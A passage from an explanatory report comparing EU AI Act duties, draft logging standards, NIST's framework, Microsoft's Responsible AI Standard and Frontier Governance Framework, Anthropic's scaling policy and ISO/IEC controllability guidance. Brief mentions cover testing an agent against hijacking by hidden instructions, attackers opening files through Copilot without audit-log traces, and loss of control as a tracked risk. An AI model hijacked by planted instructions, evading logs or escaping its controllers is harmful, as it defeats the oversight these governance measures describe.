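The "conformity assessment" for hiring software is less demanding than it sounds, because the provider checks its own quality system and documentation and then declares that they comply. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that other laws require to have an outside check. The provider of hiring software is therefore still assessing itself, as it would with ALTAI, but it must now keep evidence for an authority that can demand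 it and can fine the provider if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

### When the duties start, and for whom

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring program, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawmakers blame the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to supervise and assess compliance, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

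Some systems may be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Cooley's summary of the amendments, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. So a hiring program on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale in 2028 with no risk management file, although most software firms would find it hard to leave a product unchanged for long.

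The delay also means that a right applies before the duties that support it. Since 2 August 2026, a person affected by a high-risk system's decision can have a right to an explanation under Article 86. But the logs and technical documentation that could support the explanation are not due until December 2027, as Mahale points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). If a rejected applicant asks the hospital why the program ranked them low, the hospital might have no record from which to answer.

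Once the duties apply, Article 99 allows fines for breaching them of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for supplying incorrect information to authorities, and €35 million or 7% for using a banned practice. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, among others, so this power would matter to a large AI company selling a hiring assistant built on its own model.

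Outside the high-risk categories, the Act requires very little. Danish Standards gives spell checkers, recommendation features and navigation tools as examples of systems with no specific requirements. Providers of "limited risk" systems such as chatbots have transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act's bans apply to everyone. A new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original duty was stricter and required them to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy.

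Suppose a navigation app sends heavy traffic down a narrow street past a school. Its developer should consider this effect on society under the 2019 guidelines, but has no specific duty to do so under the Act. For most software, "trustworthy" therefore still refers roughly to whatever the developer does voluntarily, as it did in 2019.

### The standards that fill in the detail

A provider of a high-risk system has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Harmonised standards are supposed to give such phrases practical content. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. Only one of the main standards is finished:

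| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | draft; public consultation ended in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | logging | draft; public consultation ended in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | human oversight | draft; public consultation ended in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | draft; public consultation ended in July 2026 |
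| prEN 18283 and 18284 | bias; data quality | drafts; with the Commission in July 2026, ahead of consultation |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the finished EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that it covers. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027. If citation again takes three months, providers will be able to rely on that standard for a presumption of compliance only about three months before the deadline.

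EN 18286 covers the organisation rather than the product. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, mainly those of the AI Act. It distinguishes this from ISO 9001, which also takes account of customer expectations. A hiring program could satisfy every recruiter who uses it and still be of poor quality in this sense because its maker kept no risk file. The draft also had a clause on environmental sustainability, so it addressed the neglected sixth requirement at least to a small extent.

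CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out a process similar to the one used in product safety, in which providers identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, control the risks and evaluate what remains. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the company itself. Providers must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. The hiring firm would have to decide how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable, and justify its choice.

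The logging draft is Part 1 of a series titled "AI trustworthiness framework". Part 2 covers transparency and Part 3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 more broadly in its project entry for *AI trustworthiness framework*, as setting requirements for "characteristics of trustworthiness" in general. The current draft has narrowed to logging but kept the title. It defines "event", "traceability" and "harm", among other terms, but not "trustworthiness", and an engineer could follow the whole document without knowing what that word means.

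### One duty in detail: keeping logs

Logging appears at every stage, so it shows how much a label's content can change between instruments. The expert group included traceability under transparency in 2019, and ALTAI includes a yes-or-no question about recording decisions. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system becomes a risk or changes substantially, monitor it after sale, and check how it is working for the deployer.

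CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) starts from the idea of an event, which is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. If the hiring program should run a bias check every Sunday but misses a week, the missed check is an event.

The draft also gives a working definition of traceability for Article 12. An authority or the provider must be able to use the logs alone to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it was still the version that went on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than explaining a decision to the person it affected.

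To choose which events to log, the provider first decides how much traceability the system needs, based on its intended purpose and the hazardous situations found during risk management. Some features of a hazardous situation bring extra requirements. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job opportunity is arguably irreversible, and applicants may suspect discrimination only months later, when they compare experiences. The hiring firm would then need to keep logs longer than it would for a fault that users notice the same day.

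The draft links the events to the purposes in Article 12, and providers have to keep reassessing their choice. For the hiring program, the first version of the list might include these:

| Purpose | Event to log |
|---|---|
| Finding situations that present a risk | a bias check finds that women's average ranking has dropped |
| Finding substantial modifications | a customer starts using the program to choose staff for redundancy |
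| Monitoring after sale | the program fails to read a growing share of CVs |
| Helping the deployer monitor use | a recruiter overrules the ranking |

The European draft relies on a draft international standard for more of the technical detail. ISO and CEN divide the work this way because they have agreed not to develop the same thing twice. The international text provides the technical content, and the European one connects it to the law, as Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

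CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the November 2025 version of the international draft, requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Recording everything isn't the right answer, because logging costs money and can slow the system down. A provider might, for instance, log more frequently during a cyberattack than at other times.

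Logged events can come from normal operation, such as a software error or an unusual input, or from automated monitoring, which might detect bias or "drift", a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance. People can also trigger a log entry by intervening or carrying out an audit. A typical entry has a time, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. If the hospital's recruiter moves an applicant from 40th place to 5th, the entry might contain the time, the recruiter's account, the code for an override, and the two positions.

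Under Article 19 of the Act, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. They must also give national authorities access to the logs on request, a duty listed in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for human resources. The draft's longer period for irreversible harm is compatible with the six-month minimum.

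The international draft requires the organisation to identify what it must do to keep logs intact and confidential, given that people use them for different purposes. For example, a tester looking for bugs doesn't need applicants' names. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of both drafts from the German electrotechnical association, adds that formal rules should determine who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties may access logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion when they no longer need the data.

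Privacy conflicts with the need for detailed logs. Logs about job applicants are personal data, which a company shouldn't keep for longer than necessary. But an investigator checking whether the program disadvantaged older women needs to know which applicants were older women. Removing identities to protect applicants can also destroy the evidence of discrimination against them. The drafts don't settle this conflict for the provider, but the international one requires the technical documentation to explain and justify any limits on logging that result from privacy.

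That justification is one of 14 items in the international draft's list for the technical documentation. Providers must also explain their criteria for relevant events, recommend how often to log them, justify the precision of the timestamps, and describe the structure of the data. Another item covers what the system does if the log runs out of memory. It could stop ranking applicants, overwrite the oldest entries or carry on without a record, and the hiring firm would have to choose in advance and document its choice. The European draft adds a clause on instructions for use, since the hospital can't monitor the program through logs it doesn't understand.

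All this takes far more work than answering ALTAI's question, and an auditor could check most of it. But the logs still might not be useful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can formally comply with the logging duty but fail to support human oversight, because it lacks the information needed to answer the question at hand. A list of 10,000 timestamped rankings doesn't by itself show whether a recruiter had any real chance to catch a mistake.

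The problem is harder with AI agents, which reach a decision through a chain of model calls, searches and actions in other software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log for an agent's session. Mahale simulated a very simple chain of four steps: a search that largely determines the outcome, an action that usually carries out what the search found, and two steps with no effect. Mahale compared two reasonable rules for deciding which step was responsible. Under the first, it is the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which was the final action in all 60 runs. Under the second, it is the step whose own output made the difference, which was the search in 52 of the 60.

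In a hiring agent, the search might fetch an outdated employment record and the action might send the rejection. Blaming the action would leave the bad record in place. To apply Mahale's preferred rule, an investigator needs the random choices the system made during the original run, so the provider must have recorded them. Mahale tested a toy model, not a deployed product, but even there a full list of steps was not enough to determine what caused the result.

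### The American version

NIST, the US standards institute, also uses the label "trustworthy", but its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first three are that it works validly and reliably, that it is safe, and that it can resist attacks and recover from them. People should also be able to explain and interpret its output, and someone should be accountable for it and open about how it works. Finally, it should protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the rest, and warns that organisations will have to make trade-offs between the characteristics. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to explain.

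The practical part of the framework consists of four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks, using numbers or other methods.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and monitor the results.

NIST divides these functions into more than 70 outcomes. A hiring firm that achieved all of them would have tested its program for bias, documented its limitations, planned how to monitor it in use and arranged a way to deactivate it if it did not work as intended. Much of this work would also count towards compliance with the AI Act, and NIST has published tables, called crosswalks, that match its framework to others. The firm would also have assessed the environmental impact of training its model, an assessment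 that the Act leaves almost entirely voluntary.

The voluntary American list is longer in places than the binding European one, but nobody can enforce it unless a customer writes it into a contract. Otherwise, a firm can pick the outcomes that suit it, skip the rest and still say that it uses the framework. NIST issues no certificate and sets no deadline, and the government plans to revise the text. Two "trustworthy" instruments with similar content can therefore place very different obligations on a developer.

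NIST and the European draft on risk management both give developers guidance on managing risk, but neither prescribes how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

### Is an acceptable risk the same as a trustworthy system?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, three researchers at the University of Oxford, see this gap as part of a deeper confusion. They argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU has come to treat a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that this idea of trust is too simple. People's trust in a welfare office's software, for example, depends partly on whether they trust the office. The EU may therefore fail to produce the public trust it promises, and people may trust bad systems or distrust good ones.

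They were writing about the Commission's proposal, but the final law has the same feature. Under Article 9, a provider has done enough about a risk when the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". For the hiring program, the provider makes that judgment first, and the applicants, who bear the risk, have no say in it. The 2025 draft on quality management has an annex on consulting people whose rights a system may affect, but the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

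In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) take almost the opposite view. "Trustworthy AI is not a slogan", they write, because the AI Act and its standards turn it into work that someone can check. A duty to manage risk remains a general principle until a standard breaks it into tasks, documents and tests. A duty to be robust needs a set of tests and a written rule for passing them. With shared methods, an assessor can compare two providers without learning how each one proves that its product is safe.

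The same AI model can give different answers to the same input, so a tester can't demand identical outputs. One proposal is to check instead whether measured properties, such as the error rate, stay stable when the tester varies the conditions in a controlled way. A general AI standard also can't set pass marks for every sector, since a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The same proposal would therefore add a second layer of standards that set thresholds for particular sectors.

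Bisconti has an interest in the outcome, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry about Part 2 of the series, lists Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi as a chair among the specialists involved. But the logging drafts support much of the white paper's argument. An auditor can check whether a firm logs overrides, how long it keeps the logs and what happens when the memory is full, which wasn't possible when the only instrument was a questionnaire.

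The criticism still holds, because the testable parts mostly concern method. Until sector standards with thresholds exist, two firms could follow the same procedure and sell hiring programs with very different error rates for women, each having judged its own rate acceptable. Both programs could carry the CE mark. A hospital would know from the mark that each firm had declared its risks under control, but would still have to ask for the error rates before deciding which program to trust.

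## What does responsible AI require of a developer?

A hospital choosing between two hiring programs would want both sellers to publish how their programs treat different groups of applicants. Version 2 of Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires the company's product teams to make this kind of disclosure.

Microsoft has since replaced version 2 with a "re-engineered" Standard, which it describes in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published on 2 September (Mitchell, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, 2026). The report explains how the new Standard is organised but doesn't list the individual requirements, so version 2 is still the best place to see what a large company requires of its engineers in the name of responsible AI.

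### Six principles, 17 goals

Version 2 divides Microsoft's six principles into 17 goals:

| Principle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision-making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction |
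| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 guidance on reliable and safe use; RS2 failures and remedies; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation |
| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security |
| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility |

Nine of the goals apply to every AI system, and whether the rest apply depends on what the system does. Goal F2, for example, covers only systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as employment, credit and healthcare.

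The complete text, which the AGORA archive lists as Microsoft (2024), contains 87 numbered requirements under 14 of the goals. The goals on privacy, security and accessibility have none and refer teams to other Microsoft standards.

Most of these subjects are also on the EU's list for trustworthy AI. Some would fit equally well under "controllable". For example, RS2 requires a team to document how long it would take to turn off a feature or roll back the whole system. No goal covers energy use or the environment, the same subject that nearly disappeared between the EU's guidelines and the AI Act.

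### What a team writes before it builds anything

The Standard binds only Microsoft's own staff, so suppose a Microsoft team is building the hiring program. Under goal A1, the team must complete an impact assessment early, typically while it is still deciding what the product should do. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, before each new release stage, and whenever it adds an intended use.

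The team fills in a template, which Microsoft (2022) published with the Standard. The team describes the system in plain language and lists its intended uses, including who will use it, for what and where. For each use, the team lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to them. For a hiring tool, it might list the hours of reading a recruiter would save and the risk that a qualified applicant never gets an interview.

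The team then covers what could go wrong: unintended uses, known limitations, predictable failures and deliberate misuse. Finally, it matches each harm to a goal or another remedy. If it thinks a goal doesn't apply, it has to explain why.

The guide to the template gives an example of a problem this exercise can catch. Microsoft (2022) imagines a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have had short stays in the past for financial reasons. A model trained on their records could predict short stays even for those with severe health needs, making it harder for them to get a bed. Testing against past records might not reveal the problem, because the predictions could match those records perfectly. The imaginary team finds it by thinking about who the patients are, and plans to compare predictions and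 bed allocation across income groups.

How much the assessment achieves depends on the reviewers. According to the template, the product manager should at least verify that the document is complete, but a complete document can still describe a bad idea. Each part of the company has its own process for deciding who else must approve the document.

### Which projects get extra scrutiny

Under goal A2, the team checks its plans against two lists. The first is a list of "Restricted Uses", on which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits. The Office changes this list from time to time, so the team must recheck it at every review.

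The second list has three triggers for a "Sensitive Use". A system meets one if its use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, including access to employment, credit, education or healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

The hiring program meets the first, so the team must report it to the Office and follow any extra requirements that result from the review.

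Microsoft's online training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains how a review works. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who helps colleagues apply the rules, gathers the facts with the Office and the project team. They assess the likely effects on individuals and society, and look for guidance from similar past cases. If they find none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body.

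Microsoft's earlier decisions could guide later ones, a little like case law, so the tenth hiring program might not need the long discussion that the first did. But outsiders see only the cases Microsoft chooses to describe, so another company can't learn much from them.

The AI Act also covers hiring software, but it lists particular uses, while Microsoft's triggers are broader because they depend on possible effects. A chatbot that people use for companionship could count as sensitive at Microsoft because it could cause psychological injury, even if it falls outside the Act's high-risk list. However, the Act imposes legal duties on providers of listed systems, whereas Microsoft decides for itself what to do when a system meets one of its triggers.

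### Does the system measure what it is supposed to measure?

Goal A3 requires evidence that a system is fit for purpose, meaning that it validly solves the problem it is meant to solve. For every model in the system, the team must document how well the inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for. The guide gives the example of software that infers emotions from faces. Emotions are internal states, so a program that detects smiles perfectly may still be wrong about how people feel.

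The hiring program has the same difficulty. It might use years of continuous employment to measure experience, which would underrate a nurse who spent three years caring for a parent. Its output is supposed to measure suitability for the job, but if the team trained the program on past hiring decisions, it measures how closely applicants resemble people recruiters chose before. The team has to document these limitations and how far the results would apply elsewhere, such as in a different country or profession.

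The team next sets "Responsible Release Criteria". It defines the problem, chooses performance metrics and types of error, and states the result it wants for each. It then writes an evaluation plan, carries it out, documents the results before release and decides how often to repeat the tests.

For the hiring program, one metric could be the share of its top ten applicants whom experienced recruiters also consider qualified. One type of error would be ranking a qualified applicant in the bottom half. The team might require at least 90% on the metric and an error rate of at most 5%. These figures are made-up examples, because the Standard doesn't set any.

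The developer must give customers the evidence that the system is fit for each intended use. If later evidence shows that it isn't fit for one of them, the developer must correct the documentation and address the problem, for example by fixing the system or discontinuing it.

The weak point is that the guide accepts conversations with experts, marketing reports and trend analyses as evidence, alongside experiments and systematic research with users. A marketing report might show that hospitals want faster recruitment, but it can't show that the program finds good nurses.

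### Testing whether it works equally well for everyone

Goal F1 concerns quality of service, or whether a system works about as well for one demographic group as for another. The team first identifies the groups most at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women. It checks whether its data includes enough people from each group and collects more if not. Then it chooses metrics and sets the largest acceptable difference between groups, along with any minimum level every group should reach.

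Suppose the hiring program has a component that extracts qualifications from CVs. The team wants it to extract at least 95% of qualifications correctly for every group, with a gap of no more than three percentage points between groups. In testing, the component scores 98% on CVs by native English speakers and 91% on CVs by people who learned English later. The second score is below the minimum, and the gap is seven points. The team must then reconsider the design, including the training data and the algorithm. If training on more varied CVs raises the second score to 96%, the component meets both targets.

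F1 doesn't forbid the release if the score gets stuck at 93%, but the team must record any "justifiable factors" behind the shortfall, such as poor scans. It must also publish information for customers about the groups that may get worse service.

A program can read everybody's CV equally well and still favour men. Under F2, the team checks for this by comparing the rates at which groups receive an opportunity. If the program shortlists 20% of male applicants and 14% of female applicants, women's rate is six percentage points, or 30%, lower than men's. The Standard lets teams set the maximum difference in either form, so the same program would pass if the team allowed a difference of ten percentage points but fail if it allowed a relative difference of 20%.

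### Who sets the pass mark?

Throughout the Standard, teams define their own acceptable error rates, metrics and release criteria, because Microsoft makes both spelling checkers and medical software and no single error rate would suit all its products. The European draft standard on risk management also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, so developers have to set their own thresholds whether the goal is "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI.

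Missing a threshold has milder consequences than the phrase "release criteria" suggests:

- For quality of service and allocation, the team reconsiders the design, records the reasons for any remaining gap and informs customers.
- For reliability and safety, it reassesses the intended uses and updates the documentation.
- For intelligibility, it agrees a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until it can close it.

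None of these automatically stops a product. The Office of Responsible AI has clearer power over some sensitive uses. If such a use has stricter quality requirements than usual and the system can't meet them, the Office reviews the results and decides how to proceed.

The documentation still has some value, because a team that releases a biased product can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the bias. Teams must also consult their attorney about how to handle trade-offs between improving overall performance and narrowing the gaps between groups, which shows that Microsoft treats these gaps as a legal risk as well as an ethical one.

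### What changed in the new Standard

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, and the Deployer Chapter, the company's first, covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers to the public. This split is close to the EU's division between providers and deployers, which is unsurprising because Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the Standard.

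The Developer Chapter distinguishes between models, platform services and applications. Some requirements always apply, while "scenario requirements" apply only in particular cases, such as those involving AI agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post announcing the report, explains that the company can update the scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change.

One new set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Developers must use techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Version 2 had a goal on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but it had nothing specific about emotional attachment. Microsoft developers therefore have a new task in 2026, although the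 company still calls its requirements "responsible AI".

The new text also mixes the labels. One of the four objectives in the Deployer Chapter of the *Responsible* AI Standard is to "deploy trustworthy AI applications". Under that objective, teams evaluate risks, reduce them, and document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Deployments in a restricted category can't proceed.

### What Microsoft reports, and who can check it

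The figures in the transparency report are useful because written rules don't show that anyone follows them. The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has had since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers.

Over the same period, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

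These figures measure activity, so a review process that approved everything could produce the same numbers as one that stopped every tenth product. The report doesn't give the number of projects that reviewers refused, delayed or substantially changed. It also describes the 2,500 variously as cases submitted, reviews conducted and releases assessed, so readers can't work out how many products failed.

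The case studies show what reviews can change. Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, and this ability to act made it a Sensitive Use. Its developers tested for risks including hijacking by hidden instructions in outside content. They made it get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. In another case, developers of an image generator made its child-safety filter stricter, even though this blocked some harmless pictures.

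But the report gives few results that a reader could compare with a threshold. Cowork's tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but the report gives no figures or release criteria for Cowork.

Several groups can check parts of this work. At Microsoft, a council of senior executives meets every quarter to oversee the programme, and a board committee follows its progress. The company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe ones, such as biological weapons. These outside groups can examine the systems they receive, but the report doesn't suggest that they audit compliance with the whole Standard.

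Outside researchers sometimes find faults that a developer's internal checks missed. For example, they discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. Customers could not have known from the product's documentation alone that the log was incomplete.

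### A certificate for the organisation

A smaller firm could copy Microsoft's template, but it has no Office of Responsible AI, and outsiders would not know whether the firm followed the rules. Organisations of any size can use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. Its title contains none of the four labels, but its stated aim is to help organisations develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly.

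It is a standard for a management system, so it covers the organisation rather than the product. A firm that adopts it has to:

1. Decide which of its activities and products the system covers.
2. Have senior management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. Assess AI risks and the possible effects of its systems on individuals and society.
4. Choose controls, and justify leaving out any of the 38 in the standard's annex.
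5. Carry out internal audits, have management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

An independent certification body can then audit the firm. Auditors normally review the documents first, then look for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

An auditor visiting the maker of the hiring program might pick one release and ask for its impact assessment, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. If the tests showed a gap between men and women, the auditor would check whether the firm followed its own procedure for dealing with it. The standard sets no maximum gap, so two certified firms' programs could differ as widely as two programs with the CE mark.

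This makes it easy to misread a certificate. Microsoft lists nine products for which it has been certified, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. For Copilot Health, the auditor examined how Microsoft manages its work on the product, but a customer might wrongly think the auditor tested its answers to medical questions.

The closest match to ISO/IEC 42001 under "trustworthy" is EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. Both concern the organisation, and a firm could use many of the same records for the two. The commercially important difference is that a European harmonised standard can bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may persuade customers but brings no such presumption.

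So "responsible" tends to emphasise people and procedures, as its everyday meaning suggests. But this doesn't distinguish it from "trustworthy", since European law requires providers to set up much the same procedures.

### Responsible about dangerous capabilities

Some AI companies use "responsible" very differently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. "Scaling" means training ever larger and more capable models. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As models became capable of greater harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to meet stricter security and testing standards, and to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind.

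In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of protection to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. The company has revised the policy several times, including the terms on pausing, so the 2023 text is useful for understanding the idea but not the company's current commitments.

Microsoft does similar work without "responsible" in the title. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and updated a year later, grew out of voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made in May 2024. It tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale:

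- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with serious cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs at scale

In the first of two stages, Microsoft tests its most advanced models on general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because these tend to emerge before dangerous ones. It runs these tests several times during development, and at least every six months for models within the framework's scope.

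A model that shows frontier-level abilities then gets a deeper assessment. Evaluators try to bring out its full capabilities, for instance by training it further on the dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools. They rate it low, medium, high or critical for each capability. For weapons, a model rates medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It rates high if it gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with only a general science education meaningful help with a known threat.

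A model rated high or critical risk needs more safeguards, such as encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators then test it again. If Microsoft can't bring a risk down to medium or low, it commits to pausing development and deployment.

The framework and the product standard differ at almost every step:

| | Responsible AI Standard, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 |
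|---|---|---|
| What staff assess | a system in each of its intended uses | a model's most dangerous capabilities |
| What it covers | every AI system | the most advanced models, and some that Microsoft has heavily retrained |
| Who sets the thresholds | mostly the product team | the company, in general terms |
| What follows a bad result | redesign, explanation, a plan or disclosure | more safeguards, or a pause |
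| Who approves | the reviewers, with the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | executive officers or their delegates |

Suppose the hiring program runs on one of these advanced models. Evaluators following the framework would test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, while the product team following the Standard would test whether it ranks women fairly. The model could pass either test and fail the other, and the tests need different experts.

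In this comparison, the document without "responsible" in its title has the stricter rule, because a model that stays above medium risk can't go ahead. But "meaningful" help is a matter of judgement, and the executives who make the final decision work for the company that wants to release the model.

Microsoft's framework is much more like Anthropic's early policy than like Microsoft's own product standard, even though Anthropic's policy and the product standard are both labelled "responsible". In this case, a document's subject is a better guide to a developer's work than its label.

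Microsoft no longer fully separates its Responsible AI Program from the framework, so "responsible" there now covers risks ranging from unfair shortlists to biological weapons. A model rated low or medium under the framework is then subject to the program's requirements. The new Standard also has scenario requirements for frontier models, which lead teams to the same expectations as the framework.

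Microsoft's framework is least developed on loss of control, a capability the company added in February 2026. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for low, medium, high or critical risk, and is still researching how to test for the capability before deployment and how much risk to accept.

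## What does controllable AI require of a developer?

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, covers what a system needs so that someone can control it at all, a more basic problem than loss of control in advanced models. It is a 34-page technical specification for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It is voluntary and mainly offers guidance on design. Standards New Zealand (2025) and GSO (2025), the standards body of the Gulf states, have adopted it under the same title.

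Officials use the label "controllable" most in China, where it covers much more than engineering. The tests that Chinese chatbot providers must pass measure something different from both the engineering sense and this broader one.

### Two conditions for control

ISO/IEC describe controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it functions. A system has this property if it meets two conditions:

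1. It can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

Controllable AI requires a developer to give users both a way to monitor the system and a way to pause it. For example, a recruiter using a hiring program needs a dashboard to see when it is making mistakes and a button to pause it when it does.

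The specification builds on six main terms:

| Term | Meaning in the specification | Example from the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control | the recruiter on duty |
| Control point | a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply controls, such as a function or a switch | the pause button |
| Span of control | the subset of control points available for a specific purpose | a recruiter can pause the ranking, but only an administrator can restore an older model |
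| Transfer of control | a change of the controller that performs control over the system | one recruiter hands over to another |
| Safe state | a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | the program has paused and no rejections are going out |
| Out-of-control state | an unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or carry out feasible instructions | the program keeps rejecting applicants while a network fault blocks the pause button |

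In the engineering sense used here, "control" means that someone or something monitors a system's output, compares it with what it should be, and corrects it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. ISO/IEC warn that their standard on AI risk management uses the word differently, to mean an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. A firm could therefore have many AI "controls" in the management sense, such as policies and reviews, and still sell a program that nobody can pause.

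### Drawing the states

To meet the first condition, a developer has to decide which states the system has. ISO/IEC recommend that every state mean something for the system's purpose and last long enough for someone to test it. Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should put the system into it.

A very simple version for the hiring program has three states:

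```
                 recruiter presses pause,
                 or bias check fails
+-----------+ ------------------------> +-----------+
|  RANKING  |                           |  PAUSED   |
|  (safe)   | <------------------------ |  (safe)   |
+-----------+   administrator resumes   +-----------+
      |                                       ^
      | network fails                         | network returns and
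      |                                       | program obeys "pause"
      v                                       |
+----------------+                            |
| OUT OF CONTROL | ---------------------------+
|    (unsafe)    |
+----------------+
```

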